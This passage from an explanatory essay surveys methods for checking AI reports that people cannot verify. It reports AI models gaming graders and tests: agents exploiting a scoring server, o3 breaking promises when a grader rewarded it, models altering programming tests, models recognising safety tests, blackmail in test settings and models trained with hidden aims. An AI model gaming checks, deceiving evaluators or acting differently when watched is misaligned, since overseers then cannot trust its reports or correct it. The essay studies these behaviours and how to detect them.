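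Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) is a useful model for this kind of check. The auditors:

1. Rebuilt the proof in a clean environment, without running Anthropic's own scripts.
2. Ran three kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean.
3. Confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and had no placeholders for missing steps.
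4. Replaced each definition in the statement with what it stands for, until they could compare the result with the original problem.
5. Used non-closed subspaces as a negative control.

Three separately written kernels are less likely to share a bug than three copies of one kernel, although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programmers working separately can make the same mistake. Only the fourth step needs a mathematician, and it is far shorter than reading the proof, since a statement of a few lines may have a proof millions of lines long.

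A successful check shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the result is new. Novaknown reports that 14 of the 32 AI solutions the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked for problems posed by Paul Erdős were already in earlier papers. Outside mathematics, the method works only where somebody can write the requirement as a formula. For example, a proof can establish that a hospital's software never divides by zero, but it can't establish a patient's risk of cancer, because that risk doesn't follow from any axioms.

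### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Most reports have neither an early outcome nor a formal statement, so somebody has to judge them, and the judge may know less than the system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether a poor judge's labels can still train a good system. They used a small language model to stand in for the human judge and a large one to stand in for a system that surpasses people:

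1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then used it to label new questions, with many mistakes.
2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and that best performance the large model had closed:

gap recovered = (trained on weak labels − weak supervisor)/(trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

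After training on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered half the gap between that model's score and the best possible score on language tasks. For example, if the small model scored 60% and the best possible score was 80%, GPT-4 would score 70%. Rewarding GPT-4 for making confident predictions raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

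Random mistakes in labels tend to average out during training, as they did for AIM-NASH, the liver-biopsy tool. A small model's mistakes are more systematic, so it's encouraging that the large model didn't simply copy them. But Burns and colleagues could measure this only because they had the correct answers. They also point out that the real problem may be harder in two ways. Future systems will probably be better at imitating people's mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. And GPT-4 had already read a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers for a future system to read.

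Such results can be fragile, as a later attempt shows. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on the problem with a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. But the agents had access to a server that scored their attempts, and Anthropic says they exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production. A method selected by its score on one pair of models may work only on that pair, much as a biomass model may work only in the forest around its training plots.

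### Debate

Another approach is to help the weak judge. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it when an opponent points it out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which isn't much better than chance. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer made no significant difference. Groups whose votes were weighted reached 65.3%.

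Debate had mixed results for AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. On a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, debate improved judges by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a tester can measure both conditions before relying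 on debate, though this requires problems with known answers. A single critique helped about as much as a critique followed by rebuttals, so testers may be able to leave out the rebuttals.

Debate may matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using only the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one, when it got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones because the model learned to write what it would accept. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critics needed a limit of at most 150 words, because without one they grew long-winded and won almost every time, even when the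 solution was right.

Supervision could also work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this would succeed, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. For a total gap of 400 points, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate. It was between 9% and 14% in three other games, which involved spotting a liar, finding sabotage in code and stopping a simulated escape. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

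These figures come from models playing games, so they aren't the odds of a real failure. They do show how staged supervision differs from a chain of calibrations in metrology, where each link adds a little uncertainty. A single deceived overseer can make every later stage worthless, and five stages that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 59% of the time.

### Agreement among models

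Asking several models the same question takes much less work than a debate, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that something, perhaps a popular error in their training text, misleads all three in 5% of cases, and that their other errors are independent. Each judge is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three are now wrong together in about 5% of cases.

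| | Independent errors | Shared cause in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One particular judge is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

About one unanimous verdict in 730 is wrong if the judges' errors are independent, but one in 17 is wrong with the shared cause. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help, because the shared cause would mislead them too.

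Real panels look more like the right-hand column. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

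Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the "right" answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings, and a panel might do better on questions with clearer answers. But other researchers have found the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

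The correction used for repeated oximeter readings from one person can also convert a panel's size into an equivalent number of independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) did this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* for models that judge which of two chatbot replies is better.

| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
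| Hossain and colleagues: ten judges built from five small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% reached by the three leading models from different companies.

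*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. It also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that err as they do. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). The preference remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy, so using a judge from another company doesn't remove it if the two models are alike.

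It is unclear whether models from different companies err more independently than models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers reduced that share from 13.3% to 9.1%, because the readings were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent.

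Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement because it proves that at least one model is wrong. Testers can then direct scarce expert time to the questions where models disagree. Agreement supports a report only as strongly as the panel's measured rate of shared errors allows, and that rate applies only to questions like the ones used to measure it.

### Looking for contradictions

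Contradictions among a system's answers can also reveal errors. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr looked for them in systems whose answers people can't easily check. For example, a chess engine should give two equivalent positions the same evaluation, even when few people can tell whether that evaluation is correct. The researchers found that a strong engine gave opposite evaluations of some equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse over time, and that an AI judge granted bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

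A contradiction can also show how large an error must be. Suppose a model gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and its opposite a 50% chance. The correct probabilities add up to 100%, so the tester can tell that at least one of the two is off by ten points or more without knowing which.

Gorbett and colleagues extended the idea to pairs of models. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the tester can prove it without knowing arithmetic. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs of claims, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The tester can prove six shared errors. In the other four pairs, at least one of the models may have accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks like a correct answer to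 someone who doesn't know which claim is true.

In tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their answers were false, and researchers could prove from contradictions alone that at least 11% were. Checking for contradictions revealed between 5% and 78% of these shared errors, depending on how the researchers read the models. It revealed the smallest share when they used reading methods that rarely produced contradictions. Training a model to be consistent may therefore remove the contradictions without correcting the errors.

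A consistency check can show that a set of reports is wrong, but it can't show that the set is right. Two contradictory reports can't both be true, but many different sets of reports are free of contradictions, and at most one of them describes the facts. A clock that is ten minutes fast gives readings that agree with each other all day. A forecaster who gives every yes-or-no question a 50% chance will always pass the test of opposites. Regnault's comparison of thermometers could likewise rule out mercury thermometers but couldn't prove that air thermometers were right.

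Some consistency tests are harder to pass by accident. In 2025 Orr Paradise, David Gruber and Adam Kalai proposed a way to check an AI system's English translations of whale calls without observing the whales or having any correct translations. The system translates a conversation one turn at a time, and the testers check whether the translations make more sense in their original order than in a shuffled one. A system that invents fluent sentences for each turn separately cannot make them fit together, so a coherent conversation suggests that the translations reflect something in the calls.

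A translator could score well without capturing the meaning. If background noise changed steadily during the recording, a system could use it to place each turn in an invented story. A translator that always confused "food" with "danger" might also produce conversations that make sense. The researchers tested the method on human and invented languages for which they had correct translations, and its scores agreed well with scores based on those translations. Anyone who applies the method to whales has to assume that this agreement carries over to a language nobody can check.

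### From checkable to uncheckable cases

Every way of checking these reports ultimately depends on the assumption that if a system has done well on reports people could check, it will do well on similar reports they can't. People who measured high temperatures had to reason the same way, and at first they were badly wrong.

Mercury boils at about 357 °C, so a mercury thermometer is useless in a pottery kiln. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. To connect his clay scale to the ordinary temperature scale, he used a piece of silver, which expands when heated. He compared the silver with a mercury thermometer at low temperatures and with the clay at higher ones. But the silver and the clay overlapped for only about four degrees of the clay scale. Wedgwood assumed that both changed evenly and extended the conversion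 to 130 degrees, which put the melting point of cast iron at nearly 10,000 °C instead of the true figure of about 1,200 °C.

Hasok Chang describes how others later measured the same temperatures in different ways, such as by the expansion of platinum or by how much a hot piece of metal warmed cold water. Their results converged, and all were far below Wedgwood's. Above the freezing point of silver, 962 °C, today's international scale relies on comparing how brightly objects glow. This works because physicists have a law connecting temperature and glow, and have tested it at temperatures where other thermometers also work.

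For an AI system, an overlap would be a set of reports that people can check by a slow method and that resemble the ones they can't check. The tester could sort these reports into groups by how long an expert needs to check them, then measure the error rate in each group.

| Time an expert needs to check a report | System A's error rate | System B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | 2% | 2% |
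| A day | 4% | 2% |
| A week | 8% | 2% |
| A month | 16% | 25% |

A tester who stopped at a week would prefer system B and expect it to be wrong 2% of the time on harder reports. The last row shows that this would be a mistake like Wedgwood's. System A is less accurate on easy reports but more predictable, since its fourth error rate fits the pattern of the first three. The tester could reasonably guess that system A will be wrong about a third of the time at the next level of difficulty. A good way to test whether to extrapolate is to predict the error rate for the hardest group that people can check before measuring it.

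Expert checking is also slow. Estimating a 16% error rate to within five percentage points takes about 200 reports, and if each takes an expert a month to check, that's 17 years of work. Testers can get hard cases with less work by recording a system's reports now and scoring them when an outcome or a formal proof settles them. They have to keep all the reports, including the unsettled ones, because the ones that get settled first may be the easiest.

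Optimists can point out that people often can't check a report because of their own limits, not because of the subject. A proof's correctness, for example, doesn't depend on whether anyone has had time to formalise it. Many reports, such as last year's forecasts, become checkable later, and a system with a good record on them has earned some trust on the next batch. Optimists can also cite Burns and colleagues' experiment as direct evidence that a system can learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knows. And people already trust scientific instruments beyond the range in which anyone has checked them directly.

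Sceptics can reply that science usually has a law to justify this, and nobody has one for language models. Reports are also often uncheckable for reasons that make errors more likely, such as long chains of reasoning or a lack of data. Developers can't correct mistakes in such reports during training, because they can't identify them.

The sceptics' most serious point is that the system might have learned to report what a competent expert would conclude, rather than what is true. The two rules give the same answer wherever experts are right, so no number of correctly checked reports can show which one the system learned. They differ only where experts are wrong or have no answer, which is where people most want to use the system.

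A tester can partly answer this by having non-specialists supervise the system on questions they often get wrong, while specialists hold the correct answers and reveal them only at the end. If the system gives the specialists' answers even where its supervisors would have marked them wrong, it has learned more than its supervisors' opinions. Burns and colleagues ran this kind of test with models in place of people. Their system recovered half the gap between its supervisor's performance and that of the same system trained on correct answers, which suggests that it learned a mixture of answering correctly and imitating its supervisor. A good result with non-specialists would not show whether the system can go beyond the specialists, whose writing it may have read.

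On balance, the optimists are right about reports that go unchecked only because checking is slow or expensive, provided that people can check some reports at several levels of difficulty and that results at the easier levels predict results at the harder ones. Even then, the evidence supports extrapolating about one level further, not from four degrees to 130 as Wedgwood did. The sceptics are right about reports that nobody knows how to check, such as claims about another model's beliefs. Nobody has checked a belief directly at any level of difficulty, so the tester has no checked cases to extrapolate from.

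## When the reporting system may respond to the test itself

Instrument testing assumes that the instrument behaves the same way in the laboratory and in use. Volkswagen deliberately broke that assumption by equipping its diesel cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

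More laboratory tests would not have exposed this. A car that passes 300 in a row probably fails fewer than 1% of laboratory tests, but that doesn't show how it performs on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring exhaust while the cars were being driven. They needed an instrument that worked outside the laboratory, but they didn't need to know that the software existed. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20.

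Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove cheating, since hills and hard acceleration also raise a compliant car's emissions. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes how the university's findings led EPA and the California regulator to investigate. In September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

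Regulators then changed the test. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that within days EPA told manufacturers it was adding evaluations to look for such software, but would not tell them what the evaluations were. From September 2017, the European Union required new car models to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment, which is much more like ordinary use.

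Both changes work because anyone with the right equipment can measure exhaust, but nobody has equivalent equipment for an AI system's uncheckable reports. A system that answered accurately whenever people could check, and differently when they couldn't, would pass every comparison with known answers. Ordinary training can reward this behavior, so it might occur even if the developers are honest.

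### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Suppose one series ends with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a screen in front of the camera that displays a picture of the diamond. To predict the video correctly, the system has to represent the screen somewhere in its calculations, but a person watching the video would see only a diamond.

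The developers want to add a "reporter", which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to label. Two very different reporters would do well:

- A direct translator reports what the system has worked out about the vault.
- A human simulator reports what a person who watched the video would believe.

The two differ only where people judge wrongly, as they would about the thief's screen. The same is true of the system that might report only what an expert would conclude.

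More scenes of the same kind can't separate them. If a tester starts with some odds that the reporter is a direct translator, each labelled scene it gets right changes those odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(this label from a translator)/P(this label from a simulator)

When people label every scene correctly, the fraction is 1, and even a million scenes don't change the odds. When their mistakes follow a pattern, more data shift the odds towards the simulator. If they mislabel 50 of 10,000 scenes, a perfect simulator agrees with all 10,000 labels and a perfect translator with only 9,950, so training favours the simulator. Similarly, in medical imaging, an AI that copied the mistakes in the imperfect reference standards scored highest against them.

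Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove versions of both results. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. For a question about a quantity Y, the answer y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the system observes)

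where the probabilities come from the system's model. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that is optimal under all conditions will report what the evaluator would say. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

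The word "impossibility" makes the second result sound stronger than it is. The theorem rules out certainty that the system will be honest, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than the system's behaviour, such as examining its internal activity. However, its assumption that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables is too optimistic.

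### Proposed remedies

The simplest reply is that honest reporting may be easier to learn. The system has already worked out where the diamond is, so reporting it could be easier than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but want a method that works even in the worst case. For each proposal they consider, they look for a way it could fail.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
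|---|---|---|
| Someone secretly tampers with the camera, then labels the scene | Copying a fooled observer gives wrong answers | The reporter simulates a more careful observer, who would still miss tricks beyond human understanding |
| AI assistants help people understand scenes before labelling them | Copying an unaided person gives wrong answers | Training may give the system knowledge that would cost far more to explain to people |
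| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulating a person requires a model of how people think | Translating from the system's unfamiliar concepts may be more complicated still |
| Penalise slow reporters | The system has already done much of the translator's work | Simulating a person may be fast enough on the training scenes |
| Penalise inconsistent answers | A simulator might report obvious tampering but miss it in an almost identical scene | The simulator learns to make its answers consistent |

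In this exercise, one conceivable failure is enough to defeat a proposal, however improbable. That suits researchers who want a guarantee, but a certifier also needs to know which failures are likely. The secret tampering in the first row isn't a complete solution, but a certifier can use it to expose a reporter that copies ordinary observers. Its limit is also clear, since it can't test for tricks that no person could devise.

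A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality so that its answers depend on which standard applies. Developers then ask the trained model for the answers an ideal evaluator would reward. But nobody has an ideal evaluator to train with, so those answers rely on extrapolation from the evaluators used in training, much as Wedgwood extrapolated from his clay scale.

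### Do real models try to please the grader?

Many language models go through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores their outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same until the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about the grader:

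1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewards one behaviour and its leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and counted how often each showed the behaviour.

The result is a difference between two rates:

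gap = rate when the grader wants the behaviour and leadership doesn't − rate when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to give the two conflicting preferences because, in early trials with only one authority, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. Putting the preferences in training documents instead of the prompt also makes the model less likely to treat them as part of a test.

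The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
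|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by 68 in the late one. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it more honest when it learned from them that the grader wanted honesty. An effect in this direction is worrying for a tester because good behaviour in a test may depend on what the model expects the test to reward.

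The team also used harmless choices, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 programming tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

These results show that the effect can occur, but not how common it is. They come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Another limitation is that the researchers measured retrained copies, which could differ from the original in unintended ways. The researchers also had to refine their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so if another model showed no gap, a tester couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to the grader or had failed to learn what the documents said.

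There is reason to expect this tendency elsewhere, because following the grader earns a high score on almost any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as pleasing the grader.

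### Reasoning about tests and training

Some models also reason about the consequences of a test. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts of ordinary safety tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models. For example, it reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests didn't mention training.

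In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it assumed its developers shared. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them, by behaving well during training to avoid being changed. The transcripts are not evidence that GLM-5.3 does this, but they do show that a publicly available model already has one of the abilities required.

Recognising a test is more common. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on one measure of test recognition, the highest of any model tested. But a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. OpenAI found that a model may correctly infer it is in a safety test and then wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions. By the end of one training run, models' reasoning about tests had become so elaborate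 that the researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. A tester therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount, because neither the size nor the direction of its effect is known.

### Whether narrow instruments escape the problem

A model that only turns mammograms into risk scores has no plans and no goal of passing a test. If the image is its only input and it keeps no memory of earlier images, it must give the same file the same score in a laboratory and in a clinic. Its scores can therefore differ between the two settings only if the images differ.

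A tester can put a limit on that difference. Suppose that the best possible classifier, shown equal numbers of test and clinic images, could identify the source of 55% of them. The share of images to which the instrument gives any particular output, such as a score above 3%, can then differ between the test and the clinic by at most

2 × 55% − 100% = 10 percentage points

If the classifier could only guess which inputs were tests, the instrument would have no difference between tests and use to respond to. The tester's classifier may not be the best possible one, though, so tests and use could be easier to tell apart than its results suggest. Making them indistinguishable is much harder when the system is a general one that reads long documents, uses software tools and works for hours, because the tester has many more details to get right.

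Volkswagen's engine software was also narrow and had no aims of its own, but its makers designed it to cheat on emissions tests. A certifier of a narrow instrument should therefore still test the version that customers use and mix the test cases into ordinary work, much as LIGO's leaders hid a fake signal among real data.

Narrow instruments can also have the human simulator problem, which doesn't require a system to have aims or recognise a test. Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to non-agentic systems. The source of the training labels matters more. AIM-NASH, the tool for grading liver biopsies, learned from pathologists' grades, so it would probably reproduce mistakes that most of them share. A mammogram model trained on later diagnoses learns from labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the mammogram, although it can still learn shortcuts. The case for exempting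 narrow instruments is therefore strong for those trained on outcomes and tested on the kind of images they will be used on, but weaker for those trained on expert opinion.

### Internal readouts as a second instrument

If a system's answers might depend on who is checking, a tester can try to read its internal activity instead. This readout is also a learned instrument, with its own measurand and errors, so it needs the same validation as any other.

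Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading and the prompt didn't either. How much this means depends on the monitor's own error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate)/(sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the monitor flags 5% of episodes for awareness of a grader and detects 80% of real cases. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, the true share of episodes with such awareness is about 5%. If the false-alarm rate is 4%, the true share is about 1.3%, and if it is 5%, there may be no real cases. Measuring false-alarm rates this small requires a large set of episodes in which the model is certainly unaware of a grader, and it isn't obvious how to collect one.

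Researchers can validate a readout more easily when they have arranged for a model's answers to be wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes of the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer, especially from the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For instance, if the AUC were 0.90 in truthful contexts and 0.50 in untruthful ones, the method would raise the lower figure to about 0.86.

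This is good evidence that a model can carry correct information that its answers don't express, but weaker evidence that a probe would work on questions nobody can check. People have to train or select the probe on questions whose answers they know, and for those questions the true answer is again also what a careful person would believe. The probe could therefore have learned to read the model's representation of human opinion rather than of truth.

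Testers can also check a readout by altering the internal feature it is meant to detect. Højmark and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Such experiments need a control, however. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report, a British government team altered GLM-5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. Alterations derived from unrelated material, such as where to place books, had just as large an effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. If that is right, a change in behaviour may show only that the researchers disturbed the model, so they have to show that the intended alteration does something the unrelated ones don't.

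A readout loses much of its value as a check if developers use it in training, because the model then learns to produce good readings. The tester should keep at least one readout that was not used in training, for the same reason that testers keep test cases secret.

### Audits of models with planted aims

The best available test of an audit is to plant something for the auditors to find. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the supposed preferences of the reward models used in training, including odd ones such as chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

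That result suggests that access matters, which is relevant to regulators deciding what to demand from developers. But there were only four teams, and all of them studied the same model. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models with planted aims. They trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they then compared the authority it was trained to please with each of the others.

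| Audit | What the researchers planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | An aim of satisfying reward models | Three of four teams found it |
| Mallen and colleagues | Errors whenever a prompt contains "Bob" | The best probe recovered 89% of the AUC gap |
| Højmark and colleagues, own models | A preference for pleasing one authority | The average gap favoured the right authority in 33 of 36 comparisons |
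| Højmark and colleagues, models from Redwood Research | A habit of cheating on programming tests | On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another |

The three wrong results all came from the model trained to please users, which still seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute the errors to the model rather than the method, because the original version already favoured the grader and the new training was weakest in this case. Their explanation is plausible, but it weakens the validation, because the test can't count against the method if testers can explain a wrong reading by saying that they didn't plant the aim properly. A stronger design would specify in advance how to confirm that the training had planted the aim.

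*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, "honest" persona into the model to review what the main one does. Most of the results come from a single model with a planted fault supplied by Anthropic, and the method is untested on other kinds of misalignment, such as behaving well only to avoid retraining. The persona sometimes wrote an accurate review and then gave the wrong pass-or-fail verdict, so a tester who recorded only the verdicts would misjudge it.

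Planted aims may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them with a short burst of extra training, and Højmark and colleagues say this probably teaches surface patterns instead of deep preferences. A fault triggered by one name is also simpler than anything likely to arise by accident. Auditors may look in the right place because they know how such models are made. A natural aim could develop gradually over a long training run and be mixed up with the model's useful abilities, so there would be no distinctive batch of training data to find.

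The models from Redwood Research are a better imitation. They learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on programming problems that rewarded altering the tests. The team that built the audit method had no part in making these models. The method also found the larger effect in the model that Redwood's researchers had independently thought was more focused on reward. This is modest evidence that the method detects something real, since it rests on two models and one set of impressions.

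Auditors could get closer to natural cases by planting aims in several ways, including through long reinforcement learning, and by asking people outside the audit team to choose them. They should include models with nothing planted, just as the methane testers sometimes kept the valve closed. They would also need many more models. To show with 95% confidence that their audit misses fewer than 5% of planted aims, they would have to find the planted aim in every one of 59 independently made models. Even that result would apply only to aims like those planted, and nobody yet has a collection of confirmed natural aims to compare them with.
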